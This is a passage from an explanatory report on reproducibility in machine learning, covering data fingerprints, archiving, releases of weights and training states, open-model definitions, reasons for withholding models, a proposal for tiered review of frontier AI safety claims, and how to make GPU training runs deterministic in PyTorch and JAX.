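| SHA-256 fingerprint | unnoticed changes to the data or the split | flaws that were in the data from the start |

The fingerprint lets a stranger recognise the right files but not recreate them, so Sirivella and colleagues go too far when they write that it makes the exact splits recoverable. If the owner of the public collection changes it, the stranger will be able to tell that the data are wrong but won't be able to get the right data unless somebody has kept a copy. The fingerprint also can't show whether the test is fair. The team checked separately that no test prompt appears in the training data, but did not look for near-duplicates.

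The pins don't cover Claude Haiku 4.5, the Anthropic-hosted model that graded the generated programs. If Anthropic retires it, a stranger could still retrain the three models but could not repeat the grading. Publishing every generated program with its grade would at least let others recompute the averages and try a different grader. Those files would also help people who lack the compute for a rerun, which takes about 147 hours on an A100 for three models with three seeds each. The team relies on agreement between the seeds rather than promising bit-for-bit identical results.

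### Keeping the files available

A package is only useful while people can find it. When Blum and Schenkel looked up 156,743 GitHub repositories in December 2024, 3.2% of the addresses no longer worked. The ICLR figures in the previous section suggest that links taken directly from papers fail much more often. Owners can delete, rename or rewrite a GitHub repository whenever they like, so authors should also deposit the released version in an archive such as Zenodo, which accepts up to 50 GB, promises long-term preservation and assigns a DOI, a permanent identifier that keeps working if the web address changes. The *Checklist for reporting ML-based science* calls for a link or DOI that uniquely identifies the dataset, and another for the code.

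Meta's closure of Papers with Code in July 2025 shows why the identifier belongs in the paper. Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), a page by a would-be successor, reports that the site's address now redirects to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and that the leaderboards are gone. The closure did not delete any repositories, since nearly all of them were on GitHub. But readers lost the usual way of getting from a paper to its code, and some of those links existed only because authors had entered them on the site by hand. The site's guide had encouraged authors to link their README files to its leaderboards.

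Coursera says the underlying data remain public. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, an engineer at Hugging Face describes using AI agents to rebuild the leaderboards from the papers. Blum and Schenkel could finish their study because they had downloaded the Papers with Code index in November 2024, eight months before the site closed.

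## Publishing trained weights and the training record, in full or in part

Some researchers can't afford to run a published package, even if it works. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, designed its Olmicro language models for researchers with modest hardware. Training the largest of them, which has 2.7 billion weights, still takes about a week on 128 GPUs, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026). Authors can spare others this expense by publishing the trained weights, but Hicsonmez and colleagues found that only about one paper in five comes with them. Authors who do publish weights also have to decide how much of the training record to include.

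### What each kind of release allows

If the classifier team from the first section publishes its final weights and the network's code, anyone can run the model on the 10,000 test photographs and check whether it scores 94.0%. They can also try it on other photographs, adapt it to a new task, or look for kinds of mistake that the team never measured. But people can learn little from the weights about how the team obtained them. Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that someone with only the weights can't even confirm that the procedure in the paper produced them.

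Intermediate checkpoints, saved during training, let people study how a model changes as it learns. OLMo 2, an older family of Ai2 models, is a common choice for these studies. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints from each of nine language models, including three from this family, to examine the order in which skills emerge. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) used OLMo 2 checkpoints to find out when bias appears. The spacing of the checkpoints limits such studies, because if a skill appears in one checkpoint but not in the one before, researchers can't tell when in between it emerged.

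The weights alone aren't enough to continue a run as it would have gone, because the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights, usually stores information from earlier steps. AdamW, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight: one of the recent gradients (the slopes that indicate which way to move the weight) and one of their squares. If somebody resumes training with these averages at zero, the next steps will differ from those of the original run. A full training state therefore includes the averages, the position in the data and, ideally, the state of the random generator. With this state and the data order, a second team can resume the run, rerun part of it to check that it leads to the next checkpoint, or change one thing and compare the result with the original.

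In *SwaFlow*, Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) published 386 such states from seven language models. Four of the models are an experimental kind that learns to recover text from noise, and three are conventional models for comparison. All seven were trained on the same data in the same order. The code computes this order from a seed, so it can list the documents used in any training step. To test this, the team traced 170 sequences from eight points in training back to their source documents and recovered exactly the tokens (words or pieces of words) used in training.

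Oba and colleagues also used their saved states to test a fix for a problem with the noise models. These models had never been trained on partly clean texts, and they predicted the rest of a text less well after a clean prompt than after a noisy one. The team resumed training each model from its state after 1.9 trillion tokens and continued for another 100 billion, this time leaving the beginnings of about half the texts clean. The problem disappeared at every model size. Each resumed run shared its first 1.9 trillion tokens of training with the run that continued unchanged, so differences earlier in training can't explain the result.

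Even this release omits the noise generator's state, so a resumed run gets different noise from the original. The team also doesn't expect runs on different hardware to match bit for bit. Half of the checkpoints saved before 1.9 trillion tokens are missing too, including one that an experiment started from, so nobody else can start from the same point.

### How much storage this takes

Take a language model with 7 billion weights. Published weights commonly take 2 bytes each:

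7 billion × 2 bytes = 14 GB

For a full training state, suppose that the program keeps a more precise 4-byte copy of each weight and two 4-byte averages, which makes 12 bytes:

7 billion × 12 bytes = 84 GB

If the team saves 150 checkpoints over the run, the totals are:

150 × 14 GB = 2.1 TB for the weights alone

150 × 84 GB = 12.6 TB for the full states

One set of weights (14 GB) fits within Zenodo's 50 GB limit, but one full state (84 GB) does not. The team can compromise by publishing a full state at every tenth checkpoint and only the weights at the other 135. This takes 15 × 84 GB + 135 × 14 GB, or 3.15 TB, and lets other people resume training from 15 points.

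Larger models need much more storage. The model in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) has 975 billion weights, so one copy at 2 bytes per weight would take 1.95 TB, almost as much as all 150 sets of weights for the smaller model.

### Weights-only and fully documented models

Developers often call a model "open" when they have published only its weights and the code to run it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a stricter definition for AI in 2024. According to Hatta, it requires developers to release the training code, the weights and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the required information about the data.

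Some critics think even this definition requires too little. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, objects that an equivalent dataset is not the original, so a model can satisfy the definition even if nobody can reproduce its training. The definition is a compromise, since many developers cannot legally redistribute their data, but the critics are right that it is too weak for reproducibility. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework comes closer to what another team needs to reproduce an experiment, because its highest class requires the raw data, intermediate checkpoints and logs.

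EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, set the pattern for fully documented models with Pythia in 2023. It trained models of several sizes on the same data in the same order, and published 154 checkpoints of each model along with the means to reconstruct the data order. Many researchers still use Pythia, but it is dated. Ai2 notes that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, so researchers can't use Pythia to study when a model acquires the knowledge that MMLU tests.

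Ai2 has done the same with more capable models. For *Olmo 3* (2025), it released all the intermediate checkpoints, the final model of each training stage, the tokens used in training, and the larger pools of text from which it drew those tokens. On 30 November 2026, it released Olmicro, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints across five models, usually one every 1,000 training steps.

A record this full can still contain mistakes. Ai2 tried several data orders in the middle stage of training the smallest OLMo 2 model and, according to its repository, chose the third for the final version. But *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* reports that the last checkpoint from the third order does not match the published main model, and suggests that this may have contributed to a difference in performance at the start of the next stage. Anyone who uses open weights should therefore record exactly which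 file they used. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) gives a snapshot hash, which identifies the downloaded version, for every open checkpoint in the study.

Marin, a project of the non-profit Open Athena, publishes its training record during training. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) links to the architecture, data, predicted results and live logs of a model with 535 billion weights. The run ended on 5 November 2026. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) marks five changes on the model's loss curve (a plot of its error during training), including two to the data mixture and two to the length of the texts.

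Code alone would be a poor record of a run with so many changes. Hall describes a more extreme example, an earlier model called Marin 32B. The team launched it with little preparation on borrowed chips that the provider could take back at any time. When the loss later began to spike, the team altered the network partway through and moved the run to other hardware. Someone who had only the final script would train the altered network from the start, which is not what the team did.

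Marin's weakness is that its record is scattered. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) states that everything needed to reproduce Snowball, a 67-billion-weight Marin model, is public on GitHub and Discord, a chat service. The full technical report had not yet been published when the model was released. A determined reader might find every setting in old conversations, but authors should not rely on a chat service as an archive.

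Apertus, a 2025 model from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, was released with its weights, training code and intermediate checkpoints. Mozilla counts the training data as released too, but much of that release consists of scripts that rebuild the dataset from public sources, so another team can recreate the same data only if those sources have not changed.

None of these releases guarantees that a second run would produce identical weights, and Hatta points out that even a release in the highest class of the Model Openness Framework can't. Few people could repeat the training of the largest models. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), that run relied on compute donated by a foundation.

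### Reasons for holding back

Hicsonmez and colleagues reject two common excuses for not publishing code, that the authors had no time to tidy it and that the person who wrote it has left. They think untidy code suggests untidy results, and that tidying is part of the work even for an intern. The first point is a little harsh, since untidy code can be correct. But authors can also publish code without tidying it, which is more useful than publishing none.

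The risk of misuse is a better reason to withhold weights. Developers cannot recall weights once others have downloaded them, and anyone who has them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. This matters a great deal for a model that could help someone make a weapon, but hardly at all for a classifier of household objects. The developer of a dangerous model can still let a few outside experts examine it in confidence.

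Privacy can be a reason to withhold weights as well as data, because models memorise some of their training data, and researchers have extracted such data from them. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model trained on patient records is anonymous. The hospital can usually still publish the code, the training logs and the results of the same method on a public dataset.

Licences mostly restrict the data. A developer may have the right to train on copyrighted text but not to pass it on. Publishing an index of the documents, with their fingerprints, would at least let a team with its own lawful copy check that it has the same files. A more complete solution is to train on data that others may share. Oba and colleagues used a collection whose licence allows redistribution with attribution, and the Apertus team left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. This approach limits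 what a developer can use, and the data may still become unavailable later. In 2023, for example, a hosting site took down the books in the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia, after a copyright complaint.

Cost is a weak reason to withhold weights and a somewhat better reason to withhold everything else. The 12.6 TB in the example above fits on one large hard disk, which costs very little compared with a training run on hundreds of GPUs. Serving the files to many people for years costs more, and so does paying staff to document them. Authors can reduce both costs by publishing fewer checkpoints.

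Commercial secrecy caused the best-known dispute of this kind. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them, which makes it valuable for designing drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* in May 2024. They published pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm, but not the code or the weights. Other scientists could use the model only through a website that limited daily predictions and the kinds of molecule.

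*Nature* normally expects authors to share their code, and hundreds of scientists signed an open letter protesting its decision to publish the AlphaFold 3 paper without it. They objected that nobody could properly test the claims or build on the work without the code. *Nature*'s editors answered that companies do much of the world's research and that getting such work into peer-reviewed journals is valuable. DeepMind wanted to protect Isomorphic's drug business and had also consulted experts about biological misuse. It promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and in November it published the code for running AlphaFold 3. Academics could apply for the weights, but DeepMind did not allow commercial use or release the training code.

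By then, several companies, including Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery, had used the paper to help build similar models. This supports the argument of Hicsonmez and colleagues that secrecy gains a company only a little time. The delay hurt academics more than well-funded competitors, who could build their own versions while most academics had to wait. As with any failed reimplementation, a lower score from one of these versions would not have settled whether DeepMind's results were wrong.

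### When a closed model changes or disappears

Withholding weights also affects researchers who use a company's model in their own experiments. The company can change or withdraw the model at any time, and the researchers have no copy.

Suppose a team reports that a hosted model answers 80% of a set of medical questions correctly. A year later, a second team asks the same questions and gets 74%. If the company has updated the model under the same name, the second team can't tell whether the first made a mistake. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found such a change in GPT-4, whose accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Companies now often offer dated versions that stay fixed, which solves the problem until they retire those versions.

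A company can retire a model with little notice. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that about a hundred papers had used it. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access.

After a closed model is withdrawn, other people can still check a paper's grading and analysis if the authors published every prompt and answer, with the exact model version and date. But they can't ask the model a new question, so they can't find out whether a small change in wording would have changed the result. They can test the claim on another model, though a failure there would not show that the original result was wrong. Researchers who depend on a closed model can protect themselves by repeating the main experiment on a model with published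 weights.

### What a partial release can prove

Controlled access means that the owner lets selected people use the weights, or lets anyone send questions to a hosted copy. Either is enough to check a test score. When only selected people can use the weights, everyone else has to trust them, and the owner usually chooses them. A hosted copy reveals only the model's answers, so an outsider can't examine its internal workings or confirm that it is the model in the paper.

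Another option is to publish a smaller model made with the same recipe. Small models can help predict how well larger ones perform. Hall reports that Marin used its small models to predict, to within 0.2%, the performance of models 300 times larger. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the four smaller Olmicro models, and it came within 0.3 points of the largest one's average benchmark score. But these predictions are of overall performance within families that share a recipe, so they are weak evidence about any particular behaviour. If a company claims that its largest model refuses dangerous requests and publishes a small model that refuses them, outsiders still can't be sure that the largest one does.

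Authors who can't release a model can often still release its training logs. Hicsonmez and colleagues want conferences to require these logs at submission, because most teams already keep them and rarely have a reason to hide them. Each log would identify the result it supports and give the size of the dataset and model, GPU use, the training settings, the loss over time and the final scores. Reviewers would compare the log with the paper.

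Suppose the classifier's paper describes 50 passes through 50,000 training photographs in batches of 100, which makes 25,000 steps. If the log has 30,000, then either the team made 60 passes or each pass covered 60,000 photographs, which is the whole collection including the test set. The reviewer should ask which. Hicsonmez and colleagues concede that this check can miss leakage, manipulated data, and programs that look up the answers instead of predicting them. Authors could also fake a log. This is harder when the log is public during the run, as Marin's is, and harder still when the predicted result is published in advance, as Marin's also was.

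Their other proposal is to check the arithmetic behind the scores. Authors would submit the model's predictions, the correct answers and the evaluation code, preferably in an online notebook that runs without installation. A reviewer would read the code, run it, compare the output with the paper, and make sure nobody had dropped the difficult examples. This would catch a faulty metric or a number copied wrongly into a table, but it would not show that the model made the predictions, since authors could forge those too.

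Hicsonmez and colleagues timed five experienced reviewers on this metric check. Checking a short script that used only public libraries took about 5 minutes on average, and checking a longer one with a custom metric took between 45 minutes and an hour. The study was tiny, with only two prepared examples, and they didn't time how long it takes to read logs. It suggests that reviewers would have time for the check when authors prepare the files well. A conference could assign it to one reviewer per paper and publish the verdict, which would be "consistent", "inconclusive", "inconsistent" or "unavailable" for logs. Authors could ask for an exemption, for example for private data, but not for copyright, because reviewers already treat submissions as confidential.

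### Three levels of access for safety claims

Secrecy and checking conflict most when a developer claims that a powerful model is safe. For example, the prompts that test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may be dangerous to publish. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (May 2026) argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible. They propose limiting how strong a claim authors may make according to how much those authors let others check.

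The rule would cover papers that present a highly capable model as safe enough, adequately protected or below some threshold of danger. A model would count as highly capable if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The rule would also cover any paper that tests for certain dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons. It would not cover a paper that only reports a benchmark score, unless the paper uses the score to argue that the model is safe to release.

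| Level of access | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | release adds no serious risk | prompts, code, scoring rules, the exact model version and instructions for a rerun | ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | everything to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a summary to the public | strong conclusions with stated qualifications |
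| Restricted | even confidential review is impossible | the claim and the reasons for secrecy | background only, never a conclusion that the model is safe to release |

Authors would also have to list each safety claim and state which checkpoint they tested, which safeguards were on, the test setting and the uncertainty. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper. Its main claim, that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts, goes to the panel. A second claim, about refusals on a public set of prompts, is open to everyone. The third, that 90 days of monitoring found no escalation of incidents, may appear only as context.

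In the example, the panel finds the main claim adequately supported, with caveats. One is that the AI grader's grades differed from those of most human graders on about 8% of a sample, and the threshold calculation didn't allow for this. If that rate held for all 2,400 prompts, about 190 grades would be in doubt. The public couldn't work out whether those grades would push the model being tested over the threshold, so they would have to rely heavily on the panel's judgement.

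Vishwarupe and colleagues answer the objection that sensitive material must stay secret by pointing out that medical ethics boards and software-security teams already review such material in confidence. A review panel could still leak secrets or come under the influence of the companies it reviews, so they propose fixed terms, access logs, and a rule that members step aside if they have written a paper with the authors under review in the past five years. These safeguards would help, but they would also shrink an already small pool of experts. Vishwarupe and colleagues also accept that laboratory tests may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in everyday use, and they want authors to limit their claims to the conditions they tested.

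The panel would also require a lot of work, an estimated 40 to 60 hours per paper, shared among five to seven members. It would begin with at most five papers a year.

The objection that companies don't need NeurIPS is harder to answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most significant technical work there because peer review gives it legitimacy. That may be true of new methods, but companies usually make their safety claims in reports they publish themselves. Anthropic did this in the proposal's main example, the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside institutes published evaluations, but key parts of the risk report remained secret. A NeurIPS rule would not have applied to any of this, and a stricter conference might receive fewer papers from companies.

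The first year of the plan requires only five new questions on the NeurIPS checklist and no panel. The first question asks whether the paper makes a safety claim of this kind, and most authors would answer "no" and skip the rest. NeurIPS could try this part on its own, since it takes little effort and would at least require authors to name the version of the model they tested.

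## Making a training run repeat exactly on one machine

A complete training record doesn't guarantee that a second run will give the same weights, even on the same computer. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to sort scientific papers by subject. They ran the training 1,000 times with the same data and starting weights and got 1,000 different sets of weights, although all the models ended with a similar error.

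### Intended randomness and rounding

Some of the variation between runs is intended. In the classifier experiment, it comes from the starting weights, the order of the photographs and the random flips, which are a form of augmentation (random changes to the training examples). Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Seeds control all of this variation, but they don't affect the rest, which comes from rounding.

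Programs usually store the numbers used in training in 32 bits or fewer. A 32-bit number has about seven significant decimal digits, and near 100,000,000 the numbers that this format can represent are 8 apart. If a program adds 1 to 100,000,000, it has to round the answer back to 100,000,000. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

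The differences in training are usually much smaller. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the same gradient calculation ten times for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each token to the others. The largest deviation in any gradient averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005. Using 64-bit numbers would make such differences rarer and training much slower, but it would not eliminate the differences, as Warden (2022) points out in *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks*.

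The order varies because a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and many of them have to add to the same number. For example, every photograph in a batch contributes to the gradient of each weight. A common solution is atomic addition, in which the memory hardware handles the requests one at a time, in whatever order they arrive, so that none gets lost. *Determinism in Deep Learning* (Riach, 2019) illustrates this with a memory cell that holds 1, to which one group of threads adds 5 and another adds 4. After the first addition the cell holds 6 or 5, depending on which group arrives first, and after the second it holds 10. The order doesn't affect this total because small whole numbers need no rounding, but with most other numbers it can change the last digit.

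Autotuning is another numerical cause of differences between runs. GPU libraries often have several kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU, for the same operation. The software may time these kernels at the start of a run and keep the fastest. According to OpenXLA, the project that develops the compiler behind the JAX library, small changes in the GPU's temperature or clock speed can change which kernel is fastest. Different kernels group their additions differently, so two runs can differ even if each kernel always adds in the same order.

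Parallel data loading mostly affects the intended randomness, such as random flips of the photographs. Several worker processes prepare photographs at once to keep the GPU busy, and each has its own random-number generators. If the program seeds only the main process, the workers may flip different photographs in each run. Changing the number of workers also changes which generator handles which photograph, so authors should record that number.

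Researchers often fix the random seeds but not the numerical causes of variation. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models*, tried this on a GPU with six image classifiers. The three smallest produced identical predictions across runs. For the largest, two runs with the same seed differed by up to 1.7 points in accuracy and classified up to 453 test photographs differently. Xu, Liu and colleagues, in *Checkpointing and Deterministic Training for Deep Learning*, report performance differences of up to 20% with fixed seeds.

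Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues compared the two causes in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*. Pairs of models disagreed on 14.7% of test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, when only the numerical noise varied, and on 14.9% when only the seeds varied. They conclude that it isn't worth controlling one cause without the other.

### How a last-digit difference grows

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a classifier deterministically on 50,000 small pictures of ten kinds of object. They then repeated the training exactly, except that they changed one starting weight by a single bit, the smallest change they could make. This was equivalent to changing −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

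At the first step, the altered weight slightly changes the network's output for most pictures, and with it the gradients of most other weights. After the update, many weights differ in their last digits, so the two networks' next updates also differ slightly, even though both train on the same pictures. Many networks also contain units that are active only when their input is above zero. A tiny difference can move an input across that threshold, which makes the next difference larger.

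The two classifiers differed in accuracy by 0.18 points after one pass through the data, 2.33 points after two and 10.42 points after three. The gap later almost closed, with final scores of 90.0% and 90.12%. But models with similar scores can still make different predictions. In the same study, models that differed only through the GPU library's nondeterministic kernels disagreed on 10.5% of the test pictures, compared with 10.7% for models that differed in every source of randomness.

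Other experiments confirm that training is sensitive to small changes. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that networks that started with a slight difference in one weight disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of predictions after short training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network deterministically, copied it partway through, altered the copy and continued training both on the same batches. Altering a single weight early in training reliably led the copy to a different solution, but later the networks tolerated larger changes. The distance between the copies grew, but not at the exponential rate that a simple theory of chaos would predict.

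Summers and Dinneen seem to disagree with Kwok and colleagues about the timing. Summers and Dinneen trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 passes, and the final scores still varied almost as much as with randomness from the start. The results probably differ because Kwok and colleagues made one change and then kept everything else the same, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue to the end. Ordinary GPU noise also continues to the end, so making only the start of a run deterministic would achieve little.

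### Settings in PyTorch

PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, can remove most of these differences. PyTorch's guide *Reproducibility* (2018, last updated October 2025) gives settings for a fixed machine and version, but does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms. The table also includes a setting for NVIDIA's matrix library, taken from NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, the guide to its TAO training toolkit.

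| Setting | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `random.seed(0)`, `np.random.seed(0)`, `torch.manual_seed(0)` | seeds the main generators of Python, NumPy and PyTorch | separate generator objects and other libraries, which need their own seeds |
| `generator` and `worker_init_fn` in the data loader | seeds the shuffle and each worker's generators | changes in the number of workers |
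| `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` | switches to deterministic kernels where PyTorch has them | operations without one, which stop the program with an error |
| `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` | stops the convolution library from timing its kernels and picking the fastest | the chosen kernel may itself be nondeterministic, so the setting above is still necessary |
| `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8` | makes NVIDIA's matrix products deterministic | other libraries |

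The third setting changes the most. According to PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, it also turns off most autotuning in PyTorch's compiler and, by default, fills newly reserved memory with a known value so that a faulty program can't read what was there before. Some operations still raise an error on a GPU, including cumulative sums of decimal numbers, a common loss function for speech recognition, and the gradient of bilinear resizing (a standard way to enlarge or shrink images).

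Adding `warn_only=True` turns these errors into warnings and lets the program continue with the nondeterministic kernel. NVIDIA uses this option in TAO to keep existing training programs working, and therefore doesn't guarantee exact repetition for every model. Leaving the option off is safer for authors who want exact repetition, because a warning is easy to miss in a long log.

PyTorch's documentation on determinism isn't always reliable. Shanmugavelu and colleagues got an error when they asked for a deterministic version of `scatter_reduce`, and judged that the list of deterministic operations might be wrong for some systems. The current list includes the sum and mean versions of `scatter_reduce`. It also now includes `index_add_`, but PyTorch's general guide still shows an error for that operation. The determinism settings can't control kernels written outside PyTorch.

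If the run might stop and resume, each checkpoint also needs to include the state of every random number generator. Reseeding with the original number would repeat the random choices from the beginning of the run instead of continuing the sequence. In PyTorch, `torch.get_rng_state()` and `torch.cuda.get_rng_state_all()` return the states of the CPU and GPU generators. Python, NumPy and the data loader's generator have similar functions.

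### Settings in JAX

JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, handles intended randomness more explicitly. Every random function takes a key as input, and the same key always gives the same numbers. The program only has to save its current key in the checkpoint. The data usually come from another library, which needs its own seed and saved state.

The numerical settings are part of XLA, the compiler. The flag `--xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops=true` selects deterministic kernels, rewrites some operations that use atomic additions, and turns off live timing of kernels. If an operation has no deterministic version, compilation fails with an error. Researchers can turn off only the timing with `--xla_gpu_autotune_level=0`, but XLA then uses a default kernel, which may be slow.

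A better way to control autotuning is to run it once, save its choices in a file and reuse them. With `--xla_fail_on_autotune_cache_miss`, compilation stops if the file lacks a choice. Reusing the file keeps the benefit of tuning, and authors can publish it with their code. It doesn't remove atomic additions, though, so the saved kernels must be deterministic.

These flags change over time. Sergachev, in *[GPU] Add new flag xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops*, introduced `--xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops` so that researchers could exclude nondeterministic kernels and still time the remaining ones. An older flag, `--xla_gpu_deterministic_ops`, didn't allow that timing. OpenXLA now says the newer flag turns off live timing too. JAX's *GPU performance tips* warns that the flags may depend on the version of jaxlib, the package that contains the compiler, so authors should record that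 version along with the flags.

### Training twice and finding the first difference

Training twice and comparing the weights shows whether the settings worked. The strictest comparison uses a SHA-256 hash of all the weights. Riach compared sums of the weights, which are quicker to read but can miss differences that cancel out. Before he fixed a small test program, five GPU runs of it gave five different sums, all beginning −13.51447. After the fixes, two runs both gave −13.5144764725118876.

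His results also show that runs with the same final loss can have different weights. Three of the five unfixed runs had the same printed loss to 16 decimal places, but the sums of their weights differed, so the final loss is a poor substitute for comparing weights.

If the fingerprints differ, the next task is to find the first step where the runs diverge. Suppose the classifier team saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of its 25,000-step run. It compares the two runs' checkpoints at step 12,000. If they match, the difference arose later; otherwise it arose earlier. Repeatedly halving the range this way narrows the search to one 1,000-step stretch in at most five comparisons. If the checkpoints match at 13,000 and differ at 14,000, the team reruns that stretch twice from the shared checkpoint and takes a fingerprint at every step.

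At the first training step where the two runs differ, the team compares the batch of photographs, then the network's outputs, then the gradients. Different photographs point to the data loader. If the photographs and outputs match but the gradients don't, the fault is in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Riach built a tool at NVIDIA that automates this comparison. It records values at chosen places in the network during two training runs and reports the step and place where they first differ.

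AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to its Primus training software, reports that a cut-down version of the language model DeepSeek-V4 could vary between runs even with all the usual deterministic settings on, because the settings did not reach the model's own kernels. AMD compared pairs of runs and found two causes, both in the backward pass. One was the use of atomic additions in the attention kernels. However, AMD compared printed losses, and Riach's results suggest that this could miss very small differences.

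A short test can also miss a rare fault. In one of Riach's models, differences appeared only once every few thousand steps, at random places. They disappeared when he updated the GPU's driver. If a fault occurs on average once in 3,000 steps, a test of 100 steps has only about a 3% chance of catching it. Teams should therefore run the test for as long as they can, ideally for the length of the real run.

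### What exact repetition costs

Deterministic kernels are usually slower, but the cost varies enormously.

| Source | What the team measured | Cost of determinism |
|---|---|---|
| Riach, 2019 | a driverless-car vision model on one GPU | 6% lower speed |
| Summers and Dinneen, 2021 | NVIDIA's cuDNN library | about 15% lower speed |
| Zhuang and colleagues, 2022 | ten image networks on a V100 GPU | 1% to 85% more GPU time |
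| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | six image classifiers on a P100 GPU | 24% to 114% more time |
| Shanmugavelu and colleagues, 2024 | a small network for linked data | 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18 |
| Qiang and colleagues, 2026 | the backward pass of attention on H800 GPUs | up to 37.9% lower speed |

The largest slowdown Zhuang and colleagues measured was for a small network with large image filters on the P100, a GPU from 2016. Deterministic training took about 7.5 times as long as ordinary training. They call this an overhead of "up to 746%", but their scale counts ordinary training as 100%. On the newer V100, the same network took 2.4 times as long. Warden describes a training run from the same period that went from 28 to 105 minutes when made deterministic. These measurements are now mainly of historical interest because both the GPUs and the kernels have changed.

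In newer measurements, a few operations appear to cause most of the slowdown from determinism. Shanmugavelu and colleagues compared ways to add about four million numbers. The best deterministic method was 0.2% slower than the best nondeterministic one on a V100, 4.5% slower on a newer NVIDIA GPU, and slightly faster on an AMD GPU. But the deterministic version of `index_add`, which adds values at scattered positions, took 161 microseconds on an H100, compared with 12.8 for the nondeterministic version.

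In language models, the backward pass of attention is the operation that determinism slows most. Qiang and colleagues say that matrix products and most other operations lose little speed when the batches are large. In the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a popular set of attention kernels, GPU processors have to add to each gradient in turn, so some sit idle while they wait. DASH reorders the work so that they need the same gradient at different times, which made the backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as in the existing deterministic version. Even if that full gain applied in the case where determinism slows the pass most, the pass would still run about a fifth below its nondeterministic speed. Whole blocks of a model, including the forward pass, sped up by about 5% on average.

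Determinism can also take more memory. NVIDIA's TAO replaces the fast attention kernels with a plain version that is slower and needs more memory. AMD's exact configuration for DeepSeek-V4 also uses plain attention, which stores a score for every pair of tokens. A text of 16,384 tokens has about 268 million scores, which at 2 bytes each take 0.54 GB for each attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer), or 17 GB for a layer with 32 heads. AMD's configuration, which AMD calls "a correctness harness, not a training recipe", therefore works only for short texts.

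### Recording the random numbers and replaying them

Chen and colleagues developed a method for repeating a training run without fixing the random seeds. They had interviewed 20 developers and scientists at Huawei, who were reluctant to fix seeds. Some wanted their tests to vary in order to expose more faults, but then couldn't reproduce the faults they found. Others worried that a fixed seed would give a worse model.

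When a program has no seed, its random-number generators usually start from random bytes supplied by the operating system. Chen and colleagues' tool intercepts the program's requests for these bytes. In the first run, it passes on the real bytes and saves a copy. In the second run, it returns the saved bytes, so the generators produce the same sequences as before. Researchers don't have to edit the training code for this part. The saved files took up 13 to 38 KB per model.

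Even when the bytes are replayed, a GPU can add numbers in a different order on each run, so Chen and colleagues also replaced the nondeterministic kernels. They trained each model in eight pairs of runs and compared the predictions, accuracy and training losses. The results matched for all six image classifiers and for a Huawei model that forecasts energy use. The Huawei model matched only after an experimental patch, because one of its operations had no standard deterministic replacement. The new kernels caused all the measurable slowdown. Training the largest classifier took 15 hours instead of about 7.

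The worry that fixing the seed leads to worse models seems mistaken, since a fixed seed is no more likely to produce a bad model than a random one. A program can address the other objection by drawing a new seed for each run and writing it in the log. Recording the bytes is still useful when the code depends on many libraries and nobody is sure which have their own random number generators. It doesn't work for every program, because the tool can intercept only requests that go through shared system libraries.

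### When it is worth the cost

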